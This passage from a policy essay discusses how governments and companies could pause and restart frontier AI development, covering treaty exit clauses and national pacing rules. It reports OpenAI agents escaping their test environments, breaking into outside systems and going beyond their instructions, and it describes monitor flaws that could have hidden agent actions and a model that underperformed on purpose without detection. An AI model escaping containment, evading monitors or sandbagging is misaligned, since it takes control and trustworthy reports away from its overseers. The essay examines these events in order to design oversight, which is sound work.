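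Barnett also maps how each development could lead to others. By his account, eight of the other fourteen could directly lead someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developments he classes as reversible could also lead to ones that are not. For example, a state's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, but it could cause the restrictions on research to fail. Researchers might then find much more efficient training methods, and somebody could use those methods to train a dangerous model. The state could admit inspectors a year later and still be unable to erase knowledge of the methods or undo what had been done with them.

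He gives no date after which a second pause would be impossible, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it or say how many untracked chips would be too many. His closest thing to a timetable is a range of estimates for how fast training becomes more efficient, from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose a catastrophically dangerous model would take $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today. At 3 times a year, the requirement would fall to $10^{22}$ FLOP, below which the draft treaty leaves training unrestricted, in about ten and a half years. At 60 times a year, it would take less than three years. A government therefore could not safely assume that it had a decade.

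The paper implies that a period of deployment would make a second pause more expensive and less popular, whereas a restart could make one nearly impossible. Deployment would mainly add to the problems that Barnett classes as difficult to reverse, such as dependence on AI and the spread of chips. While a well-enforced pause lasts, nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and restrictions on research slow the improvement of methods. A restart could produce such a model, which might already have leaked by the time a second pause began.

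A second pause should therefore come before the restarted programme produces such a model. A government that restarts development assuming it can always stop again may be about to lose that option.

A first pause could also leave a government better prepared, since it would already have registers of chips and trained inspectors. It would keep that advantage only if it continued the monitoring after the restart. Barnett recommends several inexpensive steps that governments could take before any pause:

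- require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work;
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power and not to own chips;
- prevent chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections;
- make developers report new capabilities and accidents, and protect employees who come forward.

### How well people have predicted AI

Plans for a restart depend on forecasts, and many recent forecasts about AI have been wrong within three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel how likely AI was to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts estimated 8.6 percent, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other kinds of question, estimated 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This was not an isolated error, as the panel also underestimated progress on several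 standard tests.

Forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus have been unstable. During 2022, the median date for what the site calls "weakly general" AI moved more than ten years earlier. People were right to respond to new evidence, but anyone who had based a ten-year plan on the January forecast would have had to redo it by December.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake by overestimating the pace of progress. When the project later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the expected speed, although most of its descriptions of events were on track. The project was grading its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate the error. At that pace, a system forecast to arrive in two years would take just over three.

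These forecasts concerned what AI could do, which researchers can at least measure with tests. Its effects on jobs, politics and the balance of power are harder to define and depend on how people respond. A pause would remove some of the uncertainty by holding frontier capability constant, but it would also create uncertainty about how much the chips and methods accumulated during the pause would advance capability after a restart.

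### Features that survive a wrong forecast

A restart plan is more robust if it responds to what people observe. Suppose a government plans to let developers use 16 times as much training compute as before the pause. If it grants the whole increase on a date chosen years in advance, it relies entirely on its forecast that such models will be safe by then. If it allows compute to double every six months, the full increase takes two years, and a serious fault that appears after the second doubling will be in models trained with 4 times the old amount.

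*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical argument for rules of this kind. In its model, a developer learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and does not bear all the harm the technology might do to others. The best policy is a limit on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This limit gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the developer's preferences and however it learns, so the regulator does not have to predict either.

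They also prove that this is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee, meaning that the regulator would still want to follow it later. This matters for a restart because officials can easily find reasons to postpone or hurry it, and may abandon a plan that no longer suits them. However, the regulator must be able to measure how fast the technology is growing, and a limit on compute alone would miss improvements in methods. The best policy for the worst case may also be slower than necessary if AI turns out to be fairly safe.

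Limits on release would also help under almost any forecast. A government could withdraw a dangerous new model if developers had kept it inside monitored data centres and nobody had stolen it, but not if they had published it. Keeping the older systems in service alongside the new ones would make withdrawal easier, since a hospital or a bank could return to the model it had used during the pause. Both measures cost money and delay some benefits, as Croy would point out, and a government would have to pay for them before it knew whether it needed them.

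## Restarting within a company or a country

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its frontier training twice between July and October 2026. These pauses lasted days or weeks, too short for an overhang to build up or for the economy to change. Each pause had a clear trigger, but the people who had to decide that training could safely resume worked at a company with strong commercial reasons to continue, and no one outside the company judged whether it was safe.

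### OpenAI's summer pause

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI agents it was testing in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second is early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities.

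Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

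OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided about each research job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra had yet to be moved into more secure computing environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This resembles Gan's "learn then replay" plan on a very small scale, since safety research went ahead while the largest capability run was on hold.

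Jobs could resume only if they met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring. In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the job. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection even if everyone followed the procedure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute of the work it covers, which gives a company under pressure a reason to reduce monitoring later.

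The company judged for itself whether each job met these rules, and it was also changing them at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The new monitoring suggests that the company was making its rules stricter. Even so, outsiders can hardly hold a company to a standard that it may revise as soon as it begins to matter.

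### The September pause and the October restart

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It did not intend to resume training the model involved.

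News reports disagree about the date of the incident. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September, but IANS quotes OpenAI's own report for 20 September. The later date matches the start of the pause, since Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

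OpenAI announced its training pause several days after it had begun. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed other incidents in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI develops. That condition doesn't specify which safeguards are required or how anyone would test the company's confidence in them.

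Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI had kept a few connections to outside services, such as logging and authentication, and said the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. After engineers repaired the flaws, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

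This was a sensible test, but it covered only the escape routes that existing models could find in the time available. The resumed training was meant to produce stronger models, which might find other routes, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test as each new model improved. It has since said that it tests the system continuously with its strongest models.

Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, but without live internet access. Agents that need to practise browsing use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

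Like the moratorium on recombinant DNA, OpenAI's September pause ended because containment had improved, although OpenAI's agents had just found many flaws in that containment. The company did not claim to have solved alignment, and requiring it to do so would have made the pause last far longer than 11 days.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about four weeks after announcing the pause. For more than three of those weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have wrongly believed that training was still suspended. The delay had little effect in this case, but a rival that had agreed to pause only while OpenAI did would have stayed paused after OpenAI resumed.

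### What outsiders could check

In a pilot review that summer, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and had to use company devices that stayed in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions hidden from monitoring. OpenAI later told the two organisations that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

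The review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. It therefore does not cover the October restart, although the evaluators published their findings only a day before OpenAI disclosed the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports both announcements and mentions no outside confirmation of the October repairs.

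The terms of publication also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. That is a real concern, but a company could still let evaluators publish a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had met its restart condition, which would reveal very little about its methods.

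By November, OpenAI had turned parts of its emergency response into a standing procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its standards. All of these bodies belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it, though they may well be careful.

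### Promises to pause

OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In September, it described the summer pause as an application of that pledge. The pledge is general enough to cover dangers nobody has foreseen, but because it doesn't define an unacceptable risk, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

Anthropic once made a firmer promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed it from its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone loses ground while the danger from its rivals continues. But the new policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

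Anthropic still stopped particular activities after the change. Its models, like OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. In August, the company wrote that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. A company gives up much less in a halt like this than in a full pause, so it may accept one even without a lead.

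On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement than a pledge. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, making AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

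Several of its draft guidelines could serve as conditions for a restart:

- Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- They would store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.
- A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it led to harm.
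- Software that scores a model's work would not see its chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning.

An inspector could check most of these without deciding whether a model is safe overall. However, they cover only part of the danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and leave out the use of finished models, whether inside the company or by customers.

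OpenAI also suggests doing a safety analysis and then using partly trained versions of the frontier model to attack the environment in which it is being trained. These attackers would be about as capable as the model that the environment must contain. A company that had stopped all training would have no such versions of its next model, so it could test its defences against that model only by restarting in small steps.

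### Pausing together

A company that finds a danger and stops gives its rivals an advantage, so it has a reason to avoid looking too hard. *Coordinated Pausing* was written in 2023 to address this problem. Its scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
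4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

OpenAI's pauses included versions of every step except the third, since no rule required its rivals to stop because of what it had found. Such a rule would mean that a company lost much less by reporting a failure, but it would also make the restart harder to manage. If each developer could resume once its own precautions were good enough, the best-prepared company would gain a lead, which might encourage the others to prepare too. Requiring all of them to wait for the slowest would let a company that was behind delay the rest.

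Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. *Coordinated Pausing* therefore considers several versions of the scheme: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor or follow a legal requirement. A legal requirement would largely remove the competition problem and also bind companies that preferred not to join.

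Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a gradual approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Companies would first admit embedded outside evaluators, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and countries would eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The METR and Redwood pilot illustrates what that step could involve. Evaluators with such access can find serious flaws, but they can't make a company wait until it has fixed them.

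More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories are asking for the means to slow down, so people who disagree about when to use them can sign the same letter.

### Four options for a national government

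In response to the letter, the AI Futures Project drafted four options for regulation within the United States. The government would begin with a full pause, the simplest option, and keep it in place only until it had rules that allowed training to resume. It would then adopt either compute shares or a limit on the models used for research, and eventually a ceiling on risk. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, it could skip the pause.

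| Option | What companies must do | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all compute to serve outside customers | Whether any compute goes to training or internal projects |
| Compute shares | Use at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Who receives the customer computation, and whether the safety code and results are public |
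| Older models for AI research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which model is doing what work, and when its training ended |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a limit, such as 1 percent a month | Nearly everything an employee can see, including plans for the months ahead |

The project thinks the government could order a pause almost immediately, but in September 2026 there was little sign that it would. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

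#### The full pause

The full pause is the easiest to inspect, because any frontier training is a violation. A company could still prepare for the restart by generating training data with existing models and storing it. Engineers could also keep making models cheaper to run. If all compute went to customers, none would be left for safety experiments. In Gan's model, safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety during the pause, but doubts that inspectors could reliably tell safety research from capability research.

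#### Compute shares

Under the second option, the project would address the same difficulty by having companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and give the results to all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, it might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and the research would then reveal less about its real systems. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and allow some secrecy, for example about a model's design. The share would rise to 25 percent once the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much progress in capability.

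Companies could also abuse the customer share. A friendly outside firm might buy access, generate training data and pass it back, or the company might train on records of what its customers did. The project would forbid both. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that customers were genuine and that no such data went into training. According to the project, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if penalties were harsh enough.

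The two minimums leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed in Gan's model. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so progress would initially fall to about a third of its usual rate. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would help capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would raise progress to about 45 percent of its usual rate.

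Fixed shares would also become less restrictive over time. If total compute doubled every six months, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months, and 5 percent of it would then equal the original 50 percent. With the benefit from safety work included, reaching that level would take 14 months. A government that left the shares unchanged would therefore allow a gradual restart, perhaps without intending to.

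The project would guard against this by measuring capability and adjusting the shares. Companies might respond by making their models underperform on the tests. The project expects auditors to catch this in two ways. They would briefly train a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. This may be overconfident, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to. But OpenAI was testing whether its monitors noticed, and it is harder for a model to keep hiding its abilities through additional training.

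#### Older models for AI research

The nine-month rule is meant to slow AI systems that help build their successors. Its effect depends on the speed of progress. If a model's usefulness for research doubles every year, the newest model is about 1.7 times as useful as one that is nine months old. If usefulness doubles every three months, the newest model is eight times as useful. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

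The AI Futures Project sees other advantages. A company would probably release a model to the public before its own researchers could use it, so society would have more warning. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to serve its own aims, would also have to wait longer for the chance to do so.

Auditors would need to decide whether each use of a new model counted as AI research. A company could describe research as ordinary software engineering, since the two involve much of the same work. It could also make an old model more productive by giving it better tools. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be valuable, but companies could also mislabel other research to fit them, and the project would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

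The rule would also work poorly after a long pause. If a government first halted all training for nine months, every existing model would be old enough to use in research when training resumed. The rule would then have no effect until companies had trained new models. A government could avoid this by not counting the months of the pause, or by setting a maximum capability for research models instead of a minimum age.

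#### The risk ceiling

Under the last option, several outside organisations would estimate how likely a company's operations were to cause a catastrophe in a coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of these estimates. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if officials apply it well, because it rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for going slowly. For example, a company would have a reason to immediately withdraw a model caught trying to pass its aims on to its successor, and to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to understand.

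The assessors would have to look ahead, since they could not wait to learn from a catastrophe. They would ask, for instance, what the company would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, and whether its managers would follow the plan.

The suggested limit, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month for each company, is high. The project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three AI companies each stayed at the limit, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after 17 months. Even so, the project doubts that companies could easily stay below the limit.

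Nobody could use experience to check whether the estimates were right. A company with a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a company with twice that risk has a 78 percent chance. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that an assessor had estimated the risk accurately rather than at half its true level.

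This leaves a lot of room for pressure. If two of three assessors each put the risk at 1.2 percent and a third, chosen because it is lenient, puts it at 0.5 percent, the average is 0.97 percent and the company passes. A government could also favour one company or punish another, and it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Evading a compute rule, by contrast, takes a bribe or a lie about facts, which others may be able to expose. The project also raises the concern that a limit on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to fund long-term alignment research.

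### Starting before the rules are ready

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile in 2026. They all favour starting milder trials now, particularly a safety share of 5 to 20 percent, so that auditors can learn the work. A government that waits may change its mind or recognise the milestone only after companies have passed it.

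Trials would also make a restart easier. OpenAI had to design its monitoring while some of its training was suspended, and it said the cost and delay were great. If auditors already had access and experience, a government would not have to invent replacement rules during a full pause, and could lift the pause as soon as those rules were in place.

National rules could also end for a reason unrelated to safety, namely competition with China. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. Its rules would let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and would relax the risk ceiling if China accelerated. These provisions make the rules easier to accept in Washington, but they could force a restart when the evidence on safety was at its worst.

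### Whether standing conditions remove the restart decision

Compute shares, age limits and risk ceilings let development continue under conditions, so nobody has to declare on a particular day that AI is safe enough to resume. This may appeal to people who fear that officials would never make such a declaration. It also avoids relying on a single judgement. OpenAI avoided this too when it approved its research jobs one by one.

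However, many small approvals create many chances for error. If each of 20 approvals has a 2 percent chance of letting through something dangerous, the chance of at least one mistake is 33 percent. Most of these mistakes would probably be correctable because each approval covers only a small step. OpenAI was able to stop the run that reached the internet in September, for example. But if one step produced a model that could cause a catastrophe, care at the other steps would not help.

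The conditions also differ in what happens when nobody acts. Under fixed compute shares, development continues and gradually speeds up unless officials tighten the rule. Under OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation, a training run stops unless somebody has done the work to justify it. A government that chooses between them is deciding, as with an expiry date, whether disagreement leads to delay or progress.

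A company or government can also make a large decision by changing its rules. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as its models approached the limits, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause without ever having had to carry out a full pause. Companies can make such changes without anyone else's consent, and the public may pay less attention to a revised policy than to an announcement that training will resume. A law is harder to change, especially if loosening any limit requires a public vote or an independent review.

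If a government starts with a full pause, replacing it with standing conditions is itself a restart. The AI Futures Project would make that change when the necessary measures are ready, so the government needs a way to test whether they are. Before lifting the pause, it could have a few employees at each company secretly attempt harmless violations, such as mislabelling a training job or misreporting a customer, and count how many the auditors catch. That would at least show whether the auditors can detect what the new rules require them to detect, before frontier training resumes and their mistakes become more dangerous.

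## Ending an international pause

A government that pauses AI development at home can decide alone when its new rules are ready, but in an international pause several governments must agree that they are, and none can make the others accept its view of the evidence. Finke examines how a treaty could help. He imagines one in which China and the NATO countries cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, while some weaker states stay outside. No member can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

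In such an agreement, a relaxation condition, when met, loosens a restriction, here by raising the cap. A termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement altogether. Finke expects governments to raise the cap in steps. A high enough cap would have the same effect as ending the agreement.

### Four tests for a condition

Finke proposes four tests of a good relaxation condition:

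- **Accuracy.** Developers can meet the condition only by dealing with the risks that led to the pause. This has to hold even if companies look for ways to satisfy it on paper, or if opponents of AI try to keep it from being met.
- **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether developers have met it, from evidence that all the members trust.
- **Sovereignty.** A government keeps a realistic way out if it changes its mind about AI.
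- **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Conditions for ending a pause that accurately track safety are often hard to verify. Anyone can check whether a set date has passed, but the date is no indication of whether resuming development is safe. Progress in alignment is a much better indicator, but it is much harder to establish.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Washington showed no such fear in late 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he said people had to be careful with it. A government with that outlook would probably put sovereignty first and insist on an easy exit.

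### Seven kinds of condition

The table gives Finke's grades. He does not grade a deferred rule for accuracy or verifiability, since both depend on what negotiators eventually write.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
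| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A rule that members write later | – | – | High | Medium |

An agreement with no relaxation condition suits people who think that nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. It could continue long after researchers had solved the safety problems, because ending it would take the consent of every member. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this might apply if a non-member were about to overtake the members. However, the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, which would be hard to claim if negotiators had discussed this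 danger at length.

A fixed time limit is simple, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a surge. Lobbyists also know from the end date exactly when to apply pressure. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events may lead to disputes between governments over whether the events justify leaving.

Members could also agree to raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could then cause incidents on purpose. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few more might not stand out. Even if nobody staged incidents, the figures would cover only the models that the agreement permits. Several quiet years with weak models are little evidence about stronger ones, so Finke's medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

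Scher and colleagues list the creation of a single global AI project among their conditions for lifting a halt. Such a project would end the race between companies, but it would not by itself make AI safe, and it would still need rules for scaling its own systems. It would also require a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep everyone else paused by staying out.

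Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high grade for accuracy. Governments could leave the judgement to a council of experts. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and recommend ending the agreement once it no longer lowered that chance substantially. (Finke's sentence reverses this, apparently by mistake.) But a government may be more or less cautious than the council, or may care more about unemployment, and would then resent being bound by the council's judgement.

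Alternatively, governments could draw up a list of technical problems for researchers to solve. Besides mathematical proofs of safety, Finke considers fully explaining a model's outputs in terms people can understand, and making models resistant to misuse. Tests of resistance can easily mislead. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If governments had made the first test their condition for raising the cap, they would have raised it even though the safeguards could be broken.

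Members could also restrict AI now and set the conditions for relaxing the restrictions later, when they would know more about how safety research fares under the restrictions. But they might never agree on the conditions, and some governments might refuse to sign before the conditions are set.

### How earlier treaties handled their own ending

Finke surveys nine main treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before then. One likely reason is that the drafters expected the dangers to last. Nobody expects biological weapons to become safe enough to permit, whereas most advocates of an AI pause want development to resume. These advocates therefore have no model for the most important clause, which would define when the pause has achieved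 its purpose and can end, though four cases are instructive about the rest.

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922) on 6 February 1922. It took effect in August 1923 and was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after a member gave notice. Japan gave notice just before the end of 1934, so the treaty ended for all five countries on the first possible date. Time reported that the world had long expected Japan's notice. (Finke refers to a 24-year period, but the treaty ended less than 15 years after it was signed.) Because the minimum term was fixed, members had more than a decade of predictability and also knew when the naval arms race could resume.

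The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which countries began to sign in 1968, allows a member to withdraw at any time if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives the notice period as three months, but Finke gives it as six. The treaty's drafters took the clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty and added to it (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004). A departing country must also notify the United Nations Security Council and state its reasons, but nobody has to accept them. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind, and withdrew in 2003, though many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

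The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to let it expire immediately. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Negotiators who put the same choice in an AI agreement would make a permanent pause much more likely, even if they called the conference a review.

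The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. It had no end date but included a similar withdrawal clause. The United States withdrew in 2002, with President George W. Bush citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. This threat came from outside the treaty, as would the threat to members of an AI pause if a non-member caught up with them.

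The ozone treaties are an example of governments deferring rules. In 1985 governments were not sure enough of the science to agree on limits, so in the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer they committed mainly to research. Two years later they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order for AI, with restrictions first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Under that order, the result of failed talks on ending a pause would depend entirely on what the agreement prescribed in that case, whereas if the ozone talks had failed, industry would have carried on as before.

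### Bringing limits back

Governments may be more willing to raise a cap if they know they can lower it again. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure, called the snapback, for restoring the sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under Resolution 2231. If a participant in the agreement reported that Iran was seriously violating it, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise they returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no country could veto their return.

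Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure against Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. On 19 September only four of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. The United States had tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, and most Council members held that it had lost the right.

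An AI agreement could use the same reversal. After a report of a serious breach, the cap would fall to its previous level unless the members voted to keep the higher one. This would prevent a member from blocking a penalty for its own violation, which the vetoes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

The Iranian case also suggests that the text should specify who may start the procedure and what evidence they need, and should keep the procedure available for as long as the higher cap lasts. Even then, lowering the cap would not recall models that had already been copied, whereas the Council could restore its old sanctions in full. Models trained under the higher cap would therefore have to stay inside monitored data centres until the members were confident that they would not need to lower it again.

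### Finke's recommendation

Finke proposes a pause agreement that would run for five years. During that time, the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the pause, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could leave on four months' notice.

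He bases the notice period on how quickly a non-member could build a data centre large enough for a training run at the cap. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four. A member that saw a non-member start building could give notice immediately and be free to train when the data centre was ready. The non-member would still have to train its model, which leaves the member some margin.

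#### If experts remain divided

The new organisation might reach the end of the fifth year with no conditions to propose because its experts disagreed. The likelihood of this depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose a restart is safe, and each of twelve experts has an 80 percent chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, all twelve will approve only 7 percent of the time, but at least eight will approve 93 percent of the time. If the restart is dangerous and each expert has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving it, at least eight will approve about 1 percent of the time.

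Experts read the same research and can make the same mistake, so a majority would be wrong more often than if they judged independently. Requiring unanimity, however, would almost guarantee a deadlock. The organisation should therefore settle its voting rule at the start. It could also ask narrower questions, since experts who disagree about the chance of extinction may still agree on whether a monitor works.

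#### If one member wants to restart

Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the members agree otherwise. A government that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. A more cautious government could not prolong it alone, so the new organisation's work might make no difference.

Even an extension may only postpone the problem. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years. The two countries used that extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

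The withdrawal clause leaves a larger gap. If it resembled the one in the non-proliferation treaty, each government would decide for itself whether events were extraordinary enough to justify leaving. No member could then count on the others to stay for more than four months, whatever the agreement's official length. Four months' notice would still be valuable if the departing country stayed under the cap until the notice ended, so inspections should continue throughout. In Gan's model, a follower could overtake a paused leader in under six months once the pause had lasted two years.

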